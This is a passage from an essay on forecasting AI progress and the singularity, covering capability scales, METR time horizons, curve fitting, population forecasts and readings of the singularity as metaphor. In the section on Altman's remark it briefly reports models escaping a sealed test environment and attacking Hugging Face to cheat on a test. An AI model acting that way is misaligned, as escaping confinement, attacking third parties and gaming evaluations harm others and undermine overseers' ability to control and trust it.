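Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If one measure is the logarithm of another and either grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other. For example, a chess program with infinite strength would also have an infinite Elo rating. A claim that capability will reach infinity by a given date is therefore true on both scales or on neither, and Ord's conditions for such growth don't depend on which scale a researcher picks. This equivalence doesn't extend to a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of games won. It also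 fails for the weaker claim that growth is super-exponential, because the logarithm of a super-exponential quantity may grow much more slowly.

One calculation that economists care about also doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues multiply two numbers: how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and how strongly research effort responds to capability. Squaring the capability scale would double the first number and halve the second, so the product would stay the same.

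Stretching or squashing the scale of the ECI also doesn't change which of two models is ahead. Forecasts about events depend even less on the scale. "An AI will design a better training method than its developers could by 2029" may be right or wrong, but relabelling an axis won't change which it is. However, "AI progress will be exponential until 2029" is incomplete until the forecaster names the measure.

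### Narrow and broad capability

Both the time horizon and the ECI combine many abilities into one number. That number could mislead if the abilities don't always rise together, and there is good reason to think they might not.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. So if that feedback is strong enough, algorithms can improve faster and faster while broad capability grows slowly.

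The difference arises largely because some work is easier to check than other work. If an AI rewrites a program to run faster on the same chips, developers can time it and know within minutes whether the change worked. They can then use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, over thousands of attempts. Hiring decisions and company strategies take much longer to judge, and the results may come too late to be much use in training. Cunningham and colleagues add that data for such work may be scarce. Ord expects that performance may level off where answers can't be checked automatically, so even unlimited computation would not necessarily produce a system better than people at everything.

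Much of mathematics is easy to check, while parts of AI research are expensive to check, so ease of checking doesn't neatly separate AI research from other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making existing models cheaper to run than with designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea may take a long and expensive training run.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect rapid progress to continue, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

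In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR set out to test open-ended work by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

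These results support the idea of a gap but don't show that it is permanent. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were assessed as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that progress on checkable tasks could eventually carry over to other tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it may be hard to tell for some time whether the gap is widening or slowly closing.

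A steepening line on a graph of code optimisation could be the first sign of an intelligence explosion, or it could mean that progress is accelerating only in code optimisation.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In late November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of its progress, the *perplexity* of its models after their initial training on text. It called on other companies to do the same, as the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words in a row, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

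OpenAI wanted to use the measure in an agreement among AI companies to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the proposal, in which OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Such an agreement needs a number that every company can compute, and companies can compute perplexity without human graders or new tasks.

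Perplexity has the same difficulty with scale as the other measures. Text always contains things that no reader could predict, such as a stranger's telephone number, so perplexity has a floor and its graph must eventually flatten. That would not show that models had stopped getting more capable, because the last few words a model learns to predict may be the ones that take the most understanding, such as those in the final step of a proof.

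Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training comes after the stage at which OpenAI measures perplexity, so a company could keep its perplexity unchanged while making its models better at writing code, including the code for their successors.

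## Why early data fit several curves equally well

After choosing a measure, a forecaster must also choose a curve. Several kinds of curve pass close to METR's points but give very different values for 2030. Arguments about an intelligence explosion mostly involve three: the exponential, the logistic curve and the hyperbola.

### Three curves

Let *N* be the growing quantity, *N*₀ its value at the start, *t* the time and *k* a constant growth rate.

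- **Exponential:** *N* = *N*₀e^(*kt*). The growth rate stays at *k* however large *N* becomes.
- **Logistic:** *N* = *M* / (1 + (*M*/*N*₀ − 1)e^(−*kt*)), where *M* is the ceiling. The growth rate is *k*(1 − *N*/*M*), which starts close to *k* and falls to zero as *N* nears the ceiling.
- **Hyperbola:** *N* = *C* / (*t*₁ − *t*), where *C* is a constant. The growth rate is *N*/*C*, so it rises in proportion to *N*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *N* reaches infinity at time *t*₁.

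Suppose a quantity grows from 1 towards a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares it with an exponential that starts at the same rate but has no ceiling.

| Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.998 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.91 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

If each measurement could be off by 10% in either direction, we could not detect the ceiling from a single measurement until the quantity had grown about a hundredfold. By then, two-thirds of the time to the halfway point would have passed. METR's measurements are much less precise. Its estimate for GPT-5 was 3.6 hours, with a confidence interval of 2 to 8 hours, so a 40% shortfall could go undetected.

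With a ceiling of a million instead of a thousand, the shortfall at 100 would be only 0.01%. So data that show no bend can rule out a low ceiling but not a high one.

Early data can fail to identify the right curve even when the forecaster knows it is logistic. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier took points from a known S-curve, added random errors, and repeatedly fitted a new S-curve as more points came in. During the early, exponential-looking phase, the estimates were very bad. Even in the middle phase, with more than 40 points, the fitted curve did not match the original. It matched only once the data began to level off. This was an easy test because the data did come from an S-curve, and Crozier concludes that a forecaster probably also needs to know something about the system.

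### Infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. Their equation was

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola above. Population becomes infinite 87% of the way through 2026, on 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and used the equation to get attention.

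The curve had a mechanism behind it. Most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at supporting itself. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) explains this through invention: more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

The next table compares the equation with estimates of the actual population, in billions. The estimates for 1000, 1700 and 1800 come from *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026). The later estimates are the United Nations' rounded milestones, which the table compares with the equation's value at the start of the year.

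| Year | Equation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

When 13 November 2026 came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

For a long time the forecast did well. The list of follow-up articles in Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, includes one in *Science* from 1975 called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and another from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation came closer than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has population ahead in 1994. The two curves were so close by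 then that the exact year hardly matters.)

But the acceleration had stopped thirty years earlier. Bradshaw and colleagues find that from 1800 to 1949 the growth rate tended to rise as population rose, as it would on a hyperbola. It peaked in 1962–63, then fell while population kept rising. The equation implied growth of 1.6% a year in 1965 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth was about 2% in the late 1960s, which put population ahead of the equation's forecast, but only about 1.3% by 2000. Because of that early lead, the failure took decades to show in the population total, though someone watching the growth rate could have noticed it much sooner.

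Population growth slowed even though food had not run out. Alexander attributes the change to the demographic transition, in which people began to have fewer children than their resources could support. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise find that fertility fell while life expectancy kept rising. More food no longer led to more people. Even if it had, population could not have followed the hyperbola all the way up, because pregnancy takes nine months.

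The hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated doubles infinitely many times between the end of their data and its singularity, which they called doomsday. They thought the extrapolation was modest, and in years it was, since doomsday lay only 4% beyond the end of their two-thousand-year record.

Alexander also suggests how the loop might start again. Industrial wealth didn't produce more inventors the way food once had, because tractors could replace farm labourers but couldn't invent anything. If AI can do research, money can buy more researchers, who can create more wealth. This is a reason to expect growth to accelerate again, but we can't use the old population curve to predict when.

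### Bends that forecasters called too early

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the United Nations' forecasts for countries with declining birth rates. The UN kept predicting that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling steadily.

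The UN has a much better record on total population. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most of its projections since 1968 differed from the latest estimates by only 1% to 2%, and none by more than 5%. The 1968 projection for 1980 was 4.46 billion, against an actual 4.44 billion. Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out, as in Europe, where the UN often expected too many children and too few old people. Most of the people who will be alive in ten years are also alive today, so an error in the birth rate has little effect on the ten-year total. An error in the growth rate matters much more when forecasting AI time horizons, because METR's figures have been doubling two or three times a year.

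In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, plotted by release date from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest average squared error. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

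A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the tasks METR was then using. If the fit was right, the ceiling was below roughly four and a half hours.

The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison heavily favours the logistic curve, because METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the *logarithm* of the horizon. With squared errors in minutes, missing a 137-minute horizon by 10% counts more than ten times as much as missing a 4-minute horizon by a factor of two. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, and the previous six years of progress have little effect on it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested each curve on the same data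 they had used to fit it.

They also built a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for *reasoning*, the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do in 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. Total growth can look exponential as long as each new component takes off before the last one flattens, so future growth depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, a question they leave to others.

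The simple logistic curve failed almost at once. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3.6 hours, but doubling that still gives a ceiling of about seven hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, below that ceiling, so this one result was not quite decisive. In May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

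METR's chart can't test the more elaborate model in the same way, because the chart ended in May, before the predicted flattening. Other evidence counts against a plateau in mid-2026. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks rose steeply between March and October.

Ge and colleagues had said that they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were right that the data available in February could not exclude a plateau, but their estimate of when the plateau began turned out to be just as fragile as the exponential forecasts.

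### A hyperbola for the time horizons

Soon after GPT-5's release, an online forum user argued that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential did, which would mean a singularity in the near future. The curve was *H* = *A* / (*t*₁ − *t*)^*q*, where *H* is the time horizon, *A* is a constant, *t*₁ is the date of the singularity, and a larger *q* makes the final rise more abrupt. With *q* equal to 2, the total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

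Another participant checked the code and found the same kind of mismatch that affects the Wharton comparison. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors on the horizons. When both curves were fitted to the horizons, the exponential had the smaller error, at only 0.11. It also fitted better, by a wide margin, when both were fitted to the logarithms. The first participant acknowledged the mistake and corrected the post.

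This removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that growth would stay exponential. The same critic tried a double exponential, whose growth rate rises exponentially, and found it almost indistinguishable by eye from the ordinary exponential over the period of the data. An S-curve looked equally good, with a slightly lower error because it had more adjustable parameters. These curves give similar values for 2025 but enormously different ones for 2030.

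METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line did. It gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first, that growth has shown no sign of slowing, is weak because a logistic curve far below its ceiling shows no sign of slowing either. The second is better. When only the early part of the curve is available, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

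The faster doubling since 2023 fits a hyperbola, but it also fits an exponential whose rate changed once, perhaps when companies began training models to reason. Only the hyperbola predicts that doubling times will keep shrinking, and METR's tasks became too easy for the models before anyone could check whether they do.

The unit of measurement may also slightly change the curve's shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human working time, rather than assuming that every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes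 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but a slight upward or downward bend in the trend might come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Modis and the universal S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the strongest general claim for levelling off. His reply to Kurzweil, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap Modis thinks most people would notice. From that point, the quantity can grow only about sevenfold.

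Modis also estimates a limit for growth that has not visibly slowed yet. He claims that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches roughly 10% of its ceiling, just as a seedling below a tenth of its adult height can still be eaten by rabbits. In his examples of American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, the serious effects begin between 7% and 13%. So if computing is already changing society, it can grow by at most another factor of 14, which is far too little for Kurzweil's Singularity.

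This conclusion depends on the 10% rule, which is doubtful. Much of the United States shut down in the spring of 2020, when confirmed Covid-19 cases were well under 1% of the population. Early growth matters if even a small amount of what is growing can have large effects, which is what people fear about AI.

Modis fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 that levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths. Data for the following years confirmed it, at a time when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. But his forecast for the internet was badly wrong. He declared the rush over and expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world was online, which means that more than 60% of people outside the US and EU were online, even if everyone inside them was.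 He had allowed for a second wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow growth.

Modis's own work on population shows how little it helps to know that a curve is S-shaped. An S-curve fitted to data from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century, while one fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000 approaches a ceiling of 1,750 billion people around the year 2700. Modis gives that ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, and remarks that such a distant date belongs more to fiction than to science. But even the bottom of that range is about 440 billion, roughly forty times the peak of 10.4 billion that the UN projected in 2022. The margin of error accounts for noise in the data but not for changes in how many children people want.

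### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander answers the S-curve objection in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) by arguing that a trend doesn't have to bend at the moment somebody analyses it. When nobody understands what drives the trend, he falls back on what he calls Lindy's Law, the rule mentioned earlier that a trend should last about as long again as it already has.

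His example is a geyser. If a sign shows that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived in the last hour of a gap of more than 100,000 years. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

For AI, Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, seven years before he was writing. Suppose May 2026 is a random moment in the trend's life, as likely to fall in the first tenth as in the last. The calculation then goes like this:

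1. For the trend to last at least two more years, its whole life must be at least nine years.
2. That happens if the seven years so far make up no more than 7/9 of the whole.
3. The fraction already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance of this is 7/9, or 78%.
4. The chance that the trend changes within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

In general, the chance that the trend lasts at least *s* more years is 7/(7 + *s*). This is a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1, which describes quantities with no typical size. The median is seven more years, because the chance is one half when *s* is 7.

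Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is true only of the median. The mean is infinite because the distribution leaves a small chance of extremely long trends. Calculating it means adding the chances of surviving each further year, 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 and so on, and this sum grows without limit. The forecast is also very vague, with a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63 years.

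The rule is a good argument against a critic who insists, without further evidence, that AI progress must flatten this year. It is an equally good argument against someone who extends the trend to 2045, because the chance that a seven-year trend survives another nineteen years is 7/26, or 27%. The 22% chance of a change also includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

The answer also depends on when the trend began. The rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, but it doesn't determine when that was. METR's horizons have been doubling faster since 2023, and counting from then gives three years of trend and raises the chance of a change within two years to 40%. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, raises it to about 55%.

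Years may be the wrong unit for measuring a trend's age, because a long record of a process that keeps speeding up may contain very little growth. By 1960, von Foerster's hyperbola had fitted nearly two thousand years of population data. Under Alexander's rule, it had about a 0.1% chance of changing within two years, but the growth rate peaked in 1962–63. Measuring the trend's age in doublings would have given a more useful warning. Population had grown from about 150 million at the time of Christ to 3 billion, a little over four doublings, which implies a 19% chance of a change before the next doubling.

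The assumption of a random moment can fail as well. People tend to start graphing a trend when it becomes dramatic, which for an S-curve is more likely to happen near the middle than near the beginning. Most importantly, the rule misleads anyone who ignores what they know about the cause of a trend. For example, it gives a healthy 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which is far too high given what we know about aging.

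For AI, forecasters know a good deal about money and chips. If budgets for single training runs kept growing at their recent rate, they would reach trillions of dollars within a decade. That is a reason to expect this part of the trend to slow sooner than the rule suggests, unless AI makes its developers rich enough to pay for such runs or improves algorithms quickly enough that they don't need them.

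## Reading the singularity as a metaphor

Many people who talk about the singularity use it as a metaphor for the limits of foresight, not as a prediction extrapolated from a trend. To them, asking whether it will come by 2045 takes the metaphor too literally.

A serious argument for reading the singularity as a metaphor is that we cannot know in detail what a world run by minds far cleverer than any human would be like. To describe such a mind's plan, a novelist would have to think of the plan first, and a novelist who could do that would be as clever as the character. This argument holds whether such minds arrive in 2030, in 2300 or never, and no measurement of chips or benchmarks could refute it.

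Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The forum LessWrong associates these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The metaphor belongs mostly to the event-horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no signal returns. But people have used the image in at least four ways, some closer to prediction than others.

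### Von Neumann's conversation

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology. This progress, he wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's paraphrase is the only record of the conversation. It includes no date for the singularity and no intelligent machines, and the claim is only that history *looks* as if it is approaching such a point.

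In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single limit, not even infinity. An example is e^(1/*x*) near zero. As *x* approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, but from the negative side it falls to zero. Ulam does not explain whether either man meant the technical term. It would suit the metaphor better than a curve that rises to infinity, because infinity is still a definite limit.

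Von Neumann did make forecasts on other subjects. Ulam compares his way of reasoning from history to "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond its original domain. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately.

### The novelist's wall

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his NASA paper, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the concrete effects of the idea. Those who seriously tried to work out what technology might do found "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even stories about travel between planets seemed to belong to an age after humans. Vinge later told *Reason* that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

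This is the best version of the metaphor, but it depends on a forecast. The science fiction writers Vinge described ran into the wall because their extrapolations reached the unknowable *soon*, and he expected it soon because of the trend in computer hardware. Without that trend, the wall could be ten thousand years away, and novelists could set stories in the time before it.

### The physicist's warning

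When a physical theory produces an infinity, physicists usually conclude that the theory has stopped working. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) uses the atom as an example. Physicists first pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. But a circling electron gives off energy, so their equations implied that it would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance under an infinite force. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity should be treated the same way, as hints only that some new regularity will take over.

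A model that reaches infinity on a certain date must fail before that date. In 1960 a physicist could have predicted from von Foerster's hyperbola, with complete confidence, that world population would stop following the curve by 13 November 2026. It did so decades early. But the physicist could not have learned from the equation whether people would starve, fight or have fewer children.

Hut also applies his warning to exponential trends such as Moore's law, but it doesn't fit them. An exponential has a finite value at every date, so nothing in the curve itself shows that the trend will fail. An argument against extending it has to be based on something else, such as the physics of chips.

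### The rapture of the nerds

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity "the rapture for nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. The idea involves an imminent end of the world, possible immortality and godlike minds. The article also notes that science fiction tends to skip over how the first intelligent machine comes into being. Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* spends pages on a battle against such a machine but only a few paragraphs on its origin as a piece of security software that grew by itself on the network. *The Terminator* explains only that the military system Skynet "got smart".

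Other writers read the same imagery with more sympathy or more suspicion. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick (2012) imagines a change that is "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia [the Second Coming] but some secular mix of both". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream of freeing the mind from a mortal body. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the imagery put to political use by technology's "prophets", who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

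Anyone who expects intelligence to emerge from computing power alone can fairly be criticized for not explaining how it would first arise. That criticism doesn't apply to Good's argument, which is about how one machine leads to the next. The singularity's resemblance to religion can explain why people find the idea attractive or frightening, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

Popular Science also lists deadlines that AI researchers missed. In 1965 Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted human-level AI within three to eight years. These failures are good evidence against overconfident forecasters, but they don't show that the singularity was never more than a story, because only a forecast can miss a deadline.

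### A test for predictions

A statement is a prediction if it names an observable event, gives a date or range of dates, assigns a probability, and allows for some outcome that would count against it. The probability lets others measure the forecaster's accuracy. A single failure doesn't refute someone who gave a 70% chance, but someone whose 70% predictions come true only a third of the time is a poor forecaster.

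Six statements are assessed below. Kurzweil's two are quoted as they appear in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Altman's first is from his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which Fortune (2025) covered.

| Statement | Observable event | Date | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: he'd be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Fairly clear | 2005 to 2030 | High, but no figure | No such intelligence by 2031 |
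| Vinge: the singularity is where we must discard our old models | None | None | None | Nothing |
| Kurzweil: an AI will do everything any human can do | Clear | By 2029 | None given | A human ability that no AI has in 2030 |
| Kurzweil: we will multiply our intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI | Unclear | By 2045 | None given | Hard to say |
| Altman: systems that can figure out novel insights will arrive | Fairly clear | 2026 | "Likely" | None by the end of 2026 |
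| Altman: we are in the singularity | None | Now | None | Nothing |

Vinge and Kurzweil both made real, if imperfect, predictions, so it is wrong to say that the singularity was never a forecast. Vinge allowed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks that "wake up", people closely linked to machines, and improved human brains. He also remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Under a generous reading of the third route, this means the event he was predicting had already nearly happened.

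Kurzweil's billionfold increase fails for a different reason. Intelligence has no unit, so nobody could establish that a person had a billion times as much of it. He was far more precise in a $20,000 wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They wrote detailed rules for the test and staked equal amounts, so the bet made sense for Kurzweil only if he thought he had at least an even chance of winning.

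### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said this on the Relentless podcast in July 2026 and added, "This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed environment during a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on the test.

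In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam seems right to call Altman's remark a claim about the word "singularity" and not about a new capability. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman also says that AI has moved along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. If so, there is no event against which to check his claim.

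Altman can be much more definite. His 2025 forecast that AI would produce novel insights came true when, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. Shivam also reports that Altman said in June 2026 that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took this as a sign that Altman himself doesn't believe we have already passed the threshold.

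University of Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that "singularity" has a precise meaning. They take two conditions from Vinge, that a machine repeatedly improves itself and that its intelligence exceeds ours, and argue that current AI meets neither. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once people start using it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start. On the second condition, they argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines both climb. AI outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do.

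Riemer and Peter's first point is true of individual models, but a frozen model can write code and run experiments for its successor, which will also be frozen and can do the same for the next model. Good's argument depends only on this chain. People still start and supervise the process, so they are right that nobody has seen a loop run by itself.

If, as their second point implies, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a person, then Altman's statement is meaningless rather than wrong, and so is their own second condition. A take-off also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. An AI that was excellent at AI research but very bad at looking after children could still speed up AI research.

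The psychologist Gary Marcus takes a better approach in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, making claims that could turn out false and that readers can therefore debate. He complains that none of the executives has defined the word, then tries several definitions. He argues that technology hasn't escaped control, because people can still switch the systems off. Nobody has merged with a machine in the way Kurzweil describes, and AI doesn't yet surpass the best humans at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would.

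In Shivam's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the edge. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, thinks we could recognise it only in hindsight. He explains that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Feeling that we are at a turning point is therefore not evidence that we are. If something doubles every year, a graph of the past ten years has the same shape as a graph of the ten before, with the numbers on the axis multiplied by 1,024.

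### The price of escaping the diet argument

The dieter's mistake is extrapolating a trend. Reading the singularity as a metaphor involves no extrapolation, so neither the diet argument nor a missed deadline counts against it. But this reading doesn't help someone who has to make a decision.

Suppose a minister is considering an emergency unit that would cost £10 million and save £1 billion if a take-off began within five years. The unit is worth the money if the chance of that is above 1%. A minister who is told only that "the future is an opaque wall" can't tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 40%. Governments are now being asked to make such choices. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked them to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research runs ahead of institutions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith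 (2026) found that by November almost every AI safety discussion he came across was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow down because of it. People on either side of that debate need a forecast.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital contracts, argues that the metaphor doesn't pick out anything unusual. If a singularity is a point beyond which we cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most weather. Social change has always surprised people too, and hardly anyone in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution. Szabo accepts that computers help to improve computers and that growth might be very fast for a time, but he objects to the capital S in "Singularity", which he considers basically religious.

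Szabo is right that unpredictability alone doesn't make an event special. But his examples, markets and weather, are unpredictable within limits that we know well. We can't predict how hot Madrid will be on 10 July next year, but it will almost certainly be between 10 and 50 °C. Climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees. Vinge's claim is stronger, because he thinks we don't know the range of possible outcomes. He leaves open both human extinction and a golden age. Szabo's examples don't settle whether Vinge is right.

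Another problem with defining the singularity by what we can't foresee is that the definition makes the event relative to the observer, as Bostrom (1997) noted in the mailing list post *Re: Black Goo*. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even in the middle of an explosion of computing power.

### Whether it happens and what happens next

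We might be able to estimate the chance that AI research accelerates sharply by 2030 while knowing almost nothing about the world that would follow, much as expectant parents can forecast the month of a birth but not what the child will do for a living. The estimate depends on things people can study now, such as how much AI speeds up research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find, whereas the world that followed would depend on what minds unlike ours want and invent.

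Vinge gave dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence but offered only analogies for what would come after. His metaphor of a wall is a reason to say nothing about the aftermath, and people misuse it when they conclude that nobody can say anything about the arrival. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly argues, when discussing urgency, that we can expect profound changes without being able to say what they will be.

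The separation isn't perfect. How far a take-off goes depends partly on what the first AI researchers discover, so a forecast of its beginning will be more reliable than a forecast of its later stages. A decision may also depend on the aftermath. The minister's £1 billion figure, for example, was a guess about what a take-off would do, and the wall is a good reason to distrust it.

### Measurements the image suggests

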